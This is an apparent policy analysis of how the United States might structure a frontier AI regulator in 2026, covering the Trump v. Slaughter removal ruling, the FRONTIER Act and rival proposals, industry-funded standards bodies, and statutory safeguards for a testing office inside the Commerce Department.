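Some public body has to run the compulsory tests and make the licensing decisions that universities can't. The record of older agencies gives good reason to fear that a department with other work will do this badly. But that justifies a separate agency only if the agency would distort the task less and the improvement would be worth the time and money. The Tennessee Valley Authority drifted from its purpose although it was separate, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept some of its predecessor's attitudes for years after the split. In the United States, a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 has also changed what separation can provide.

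### Objections to a new agency

Writers for the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute, two think tanks that favour light regulation, and for the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, have objected to a new AI agency. They argue mainly that it would take years to set up, compete for the few available experts, be captured by the companies it regulates, and gain authority over the whole economy.

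A separate agency can take time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after the law creating it passed. Using an existing department saves time only if it already has people who can start the work. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the July text for creating this position in a single line of its definitions, with no money and no hiring powers. The commerce secretary would have to find an under secretary, who would then have to recruit a staff, before anyone could draft a rule.

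The shortage of experts is an argument against having many AI bodies, whether or not they are separate agencies. A new Commerce Department office that did not build on the department's existing testing centre would compete with it for staff, just as a new agency would. Congress could avoid some of this competition by moving the centre's staff into the new body, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators.

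It is harder to say whether a separate agency or an existing department is more prone to capture by industry. There are roughly five frontier developers, so a separate AI regulator would deal with the same few companies every week, learn much of what it knows from them and hire their former staff. A department with wider duties also hears from other industries, including banks that would suffer if a model helped criminals break into their systems. But the Commerce Department has a duty to help American companies grow, which a safety agency would not have.

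Critics also fear that large companies would use a licensing agency to keep out smaller rivals. Congress can reduce that risk by exempting smaller companies. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the annual audit applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and the duty to hire an outside verifier starts at $10 billion.

The worry about authority over the whole economy is strongest if an agency's mandate covers "AI" in general, because AI is becoming part of most products. Congress could instead define the mandate by how a developer trains a model. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and lets the under secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. That limit would keep the office from expanding its own mandate, but it would also exclude a dangerous model trained with less computing until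 Congress passed another law. Under a 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

For ninety years, the main legal advantage of a separate American agency was that Congress could protect its leaders from dismissal. The Supreme Court established this in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), after President Roosevelt dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of the reasons the law allowed: inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court ruled against him because it thought the commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the president's.

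In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

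The Supreme Court held that the limit on dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the commission writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges cases against them and sues in federal court. He concluded that these are all executive powers, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use them. An agency that wrote and enforced rules for AI developers would have the same powers. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, except for its observation that the president need not be able to dismiss the officials of an agency with no executive power.

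The majority left three matters undecided:

- Bodies without executive power. Roberts cited an earlier ruling that some powers "of an investigative and informative nature" merely help Congress do its own work.
- The Federal Reserve, to the extent that it follows the tradition of the country's first two national banks.
- Specialised courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges have their own protection from dismissal.

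Roberts added that the Court was not deciding about officials who were not before it, so the ruling does not settle what protection ordinary civil servants may have. The ruling also did not abolish the commission. According to a footnote, the Court in earlier cases struck out the invalid protection and left the rest of the statute in force. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that independence had been central to Congress's reasons for creating such agencies.

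A second ruling that day, *Trump v. Cook*, treated the Federal Reserve differently. Jones Day (2026), in *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies*, reads the ruling as upholding a narrow limit on dismissal because of the long tradition of independent monetary policy. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stresses the narrower point that the administration had not given the Fed official a chance to argue her case. Neither reading helps an AI regulator much, because AI has no comparable history.

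The exception for bodies without executive power is more useful. Congress could probably create an AI research and testing office alongside the Government Accountability Office and protect its head from being fired by the president. The office could study models, publish its findings and advise on new laws, but it could not license a model, fine a developer or stop a release. Its dependence on Congress would also be a serious weakness. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and a new majority closed it in 1995 by ending its funding.

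### What separation still provides

Separation still removes the older task that would compete for the staff's time, along with the department head between the testers and the president. When a department hosts the office, an official who wants to soften a finding can ask the secretary or the secretary's deputy, and the public may never hear of it. In a separate agency, the official has to persuade the person whose name is on the finding or get the president to dismiss that person.

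A dismissal is at least public. Journalists report it, legislators can ask about it, and the Senate must normally approve a permanent successor. The political damage may be small, though, for a president whose party controls the Senate. Roberts regards the president's control as an advantage, because voters then know whom to blame when an agency fails. But that argument works only if voters can find out about the failure, and an AI regulator's worst mistakes may concern unreleased models and secret tests.

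Multi-member commissions used to provide another kind of public record, because minority-party members could publish dissents. A president who can dismiss those members can now end the dissents by removing them from the commission.

Separate agencies make their own budget requests and employ their own staff, so outsiders can see when they lose money or people. Congress can give a hosted office many of these advantages by law, but it can't easily free the host from its other work. The ruling therefore weakens the American case for a separate agency, since separation costs as much as before and protects less, but does not destroy it. In countries where legislatures can still protect regulators from dismissal, the older argument for separate agencies is unchanged.

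### The proposals of 2026

President Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, took this as a warning to anyone designing a regulator. He argues that the leading proposals all ultimately rely on a federal official whom the president can dismiss (Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

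*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a separate five-member commission with powers to investigate, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, would prefer the commission to be independent but thinks Congress probably lacks the power to make it so. The president might instead publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would be embarrassing.

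Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a cabinet department for AI and a pause on advanced AI development that, according to Gadinis, would last until the department exists. Few officials are closer to the president than a cabinet secretary. But a pause written into law would, if enforced, bind companies regardless of who led the department.

Most of the other public proposals use the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, its secretary would appoint the under secretary for AI security without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The bill has since gained a revised version, with an Office of AI Security in the department. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the July version would work:

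1. Each of the largest developers hires an independent verification organisation that the under secretary has licensed.
2. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours.
3. The secretary can suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. Renewing the order requires a new finding.
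4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

This power would let the secretary stop a model, including one that a company uses only internally. But no other federal official or agency could then restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, even if the secretary declined to act.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. California's and New York's regulators are among the few AI regulators with legal powers whose heads no president can dismiss, so the ban would remove an important safeguard. The bill would preserve part of that safeguard by letting state attorneys general who opt in enforce its transparency and verification rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Americans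 for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Congress to preserve states' right to go further than federal law.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that it would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under current law. Current law includes blunt powers such as export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June, leading the company to temporarily disable two of its models. A new regulator can therefore leave the government with less power than before if its statute prevents the use of existing powers.

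The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in July, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act is less developed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government testers would work inside the companies, so no developer would choose or pay its own testers. Testers who spend years in one company can come to share its point of view, which is why bank regulators rotate the examiners they station inside large banks.

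### Bodies modelled on finance and accounting

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerages. Its members pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

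Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write a plan of the same type. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal, explains its appeal. AI companies disliked the government's unpredictable interventions and wanted clearer rules, and banks wanted protection from AI-assisted attacks. Both would have a say in the standards.

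Reports disagree about who would supervise this body. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said in July that it would report to the SEC, while Gadinis wrote in September that it would report to a Treasury official. Bloomberg's account is more detailed, but its sources also said that the plan could change. The plan may have changed by September, or one account may be mistaken.

The choice between the SEC and the Treasury would make little difference to independence, because after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss the SEC's commissioners as well as Treasury officials. It would matter more for expertise. The SEC has long supervised a private regulator, but its main task is protecting investors, and it knows little about biological weapons.

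Gadinis proposes governing AI the way accounting standards are governed, without a federal regulator. The accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation. In 2009, securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over its decisions. A similar AI board would write requirements for frontier developers, and outside auditors would check that each company had met them.

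Accounting is a less reassuring example than this history suggests. The United States already had private accounting standards and private auditors when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after years of misleading accounts and large fees to its auditor. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and by making companies' payments to the American standards board compulsory. Accounting standards also depend on a public regulator that requires companies to follow them. An AI standards board would need the same backing from the officials Gadinis wants to keep at a distance.

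| Proposal | Who appoints and dismisses | Who pays | Can it block a release? | Must it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | The president | Possibly AI companies | Yes, in an emergency; licensing undecided | Perhaps a risk report within 90 days, with a public version |
| Treasury-backed body | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Hassabis's standards body | A board of technical experts under federal oversight; details open | AI companies | Not at first; later, review becomes a condition of release | Undecided |
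| Gadinis's standards board | A foundation, with a veto for regulators | Industry, through the foundation | No | Its standards |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The commerce secretary | No budget in the bill; limited fees | The secretary can, for limited periods | Developers publish their safety frameworks and redacted audits |

The proposals that would keep a body furthest from the president give it the least power over companies. *Slaughter* makes this trade-off hard to avoid. A private board that only writes standards has no executive power, so the president has no say in who runs it. If the law bars companies from releasing a model without the board's approval, the board is deciding how the law applies, and courts will expect an official to supervise it. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private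 body probably can't hold that power alone. Hassabis's body would face this problem when it moved from its voluntary stage to its compulsory one.

### The weaknesses of industry funding

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and many securities with top ratings later failed. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by requiring public members of its board to outnumber industry members. The article, co-written by former AI officials from NSA and NIST, warns of "composition drift", in which public members may acquire conflicts of interest and the board can move towards the industry while the official count of seats stays the same.

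The comparison with rating agencies best fits proposals that let a company choose its evaluator. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another, which gave every agency a reason to be generous. A brokerage can't replace FINRA with a more lenient regulator. A compulsory fee paid to a single body is therefore safer than a contract with an evaluator the company has chosen. By this test, the FRONTIER Act's verifiers carry more risk than a FINRA-style body, since each developer hires its own. The bill partly addresses this by licensing the verifiers and having the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether they remain independent of the industry.

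The Council's article recommends separating three jobs and their funding. Only non-industry money would pay for writing the safety specifications, companies would fund shared testing equipment, and evaluation would be separate from both. This is sensible, because a company can influence a standard far more easily than it can corrupt a shared computing system. But the arrangement needs reliable public funding, which the federal testing centre has never had.

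A private body with early access to every frontier model would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and its tests would produce military secrets. If it worked too closely with intelligence agencies, it could become an extension of them without being subject to the same safeguards. Allied governments might hesitate to accept standards from a body that American companies paid for. Unless the law guaranteed access, the body could evaluate only what the companies chose to show it.

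Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, argues from financial history that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government examine developers at first, because there is not yet a market of independent private evaluators. Approved private firms could gradually take over the work if that market develops. Starting with public testers seems better, since there are only about five developers to examine and it is easier to hand work to private firms later than to take it away once they have built a business on it.

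### Protections for an office inside a department

If Congress keeps AI testing and regulation in the Commerce Department, it can still write protections into law. Each guards against a particular loss, but a determined government can get around most of them.

| Protection | What it guards against | What a determined government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own statute | Loss of focus; abolition by the host | Leave posts empty or stop the work; Congress can repeal the statute |
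| Its own budget line | Loss of money to older tasks | Spend slowly, or ask Congress for less |
| A head whom the Senate confirms | Weak leadership; quiet pressure from the host | Dismiss the head and appoint someone temporarily |
| Its own hiring powers | Unfilled posts | Freeze hiring or dismiss staff |
| Guaranteed access to models | Dependence on companies' consent | Tell staff not to use it |
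| A duty to publish | Loss of openness | Delay, or classify the findings |
| A dated review of the host | Drift that nobody notices | Ignore the result |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* shows that in June 2026 legislators considered giving the Commerce Department's testing centre its own statute. The draft of GAAIA, the Great American AI Act, would also have authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Its successor, the July FRONTIER Act, dropped all of this and did not mention the centre. Protections for funding and hiring may be the easiest to lose in drafting, since fewer people campaign for them than for emergency powers.

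A budget line reserves money but can't make officials spend it. A 1974 law limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. But in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion of foreign aid frozen as the deadline for spending it arrived. Compulsory fees avoid Congress's annual cuts, but they can't make officials spend the money either, as the case of the FDA's tobacco centre showed.

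Senate confirmation gives an office's head some standing with the department and makes the head answer senators' questions under oath before starting work, but it doesn't protect the head afterwards. Congress could require the president to explain a dismissal, as it does for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in federal agencies. The law on inspectors general requires 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving the notice. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. It may be more useful for the statute to allow only the office's senior career official to serve as temporary head, because a president would then gain less by leaving the post empty.

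Guaranteed access mainly limits what companies can withhold. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that the June 2026 order gave the government 30 days of voluntary early access, down from 90 in previous drafts. The 2025 bill that Biometric Update describes would instead have required developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a tester who has them can examine the model much more closely than one who can only ask it questions.

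Access is of little use without enough staff. OpenAI's plan for a federal framework would require testing by the Commerce Department's centre, but the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were unfinished at a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as the centre had the capacity to test. A government could therefore weaken the tests by leaving the centre too short of engineers to meet its deadlines. Congress could instead make releases wait for the tests, but an understaffed centre would then delay every model, including safe ones. A compromise would let the centre extend the deadline once, with a public explanation.

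A duty to publish is the best protection against quiet interference, if it has a deadline and someone can enforce it. The statute could require a public summary of each completed test, with a classified annex for Congress, within, say, 60 days, and let any member of the public sue if the summary is late. Courts have sometimes accepted that people suffer an injury when the government withholds information a law entitles them to, so such a suit would have a reasonable chance of being heard. Officials could still classify too much, and judges rarely second-guess them on national security. But officials would have to make those classification decisions in writing, and a congressional committee with the annex could see what they had left out of the summary.

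A review at a set date would assess whether the host department still suits the work. Three years after the testing office opened, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could report on how many posts were filled, how many tests the office had finished and published, how often the department had changed its findings, and whether its staff had been lent to other work. The GAO belongs to Congress, so the president can't dismiss its head over an unwelcome report. The GAO could recommend that the testing office leave the Commerce Department, but only Congress could move it. A clause that closed the office unless Congress renewed it would put pressure on Congress to vote, but Congress often misses deadlines, so the office could close simply because no vote was held in time.
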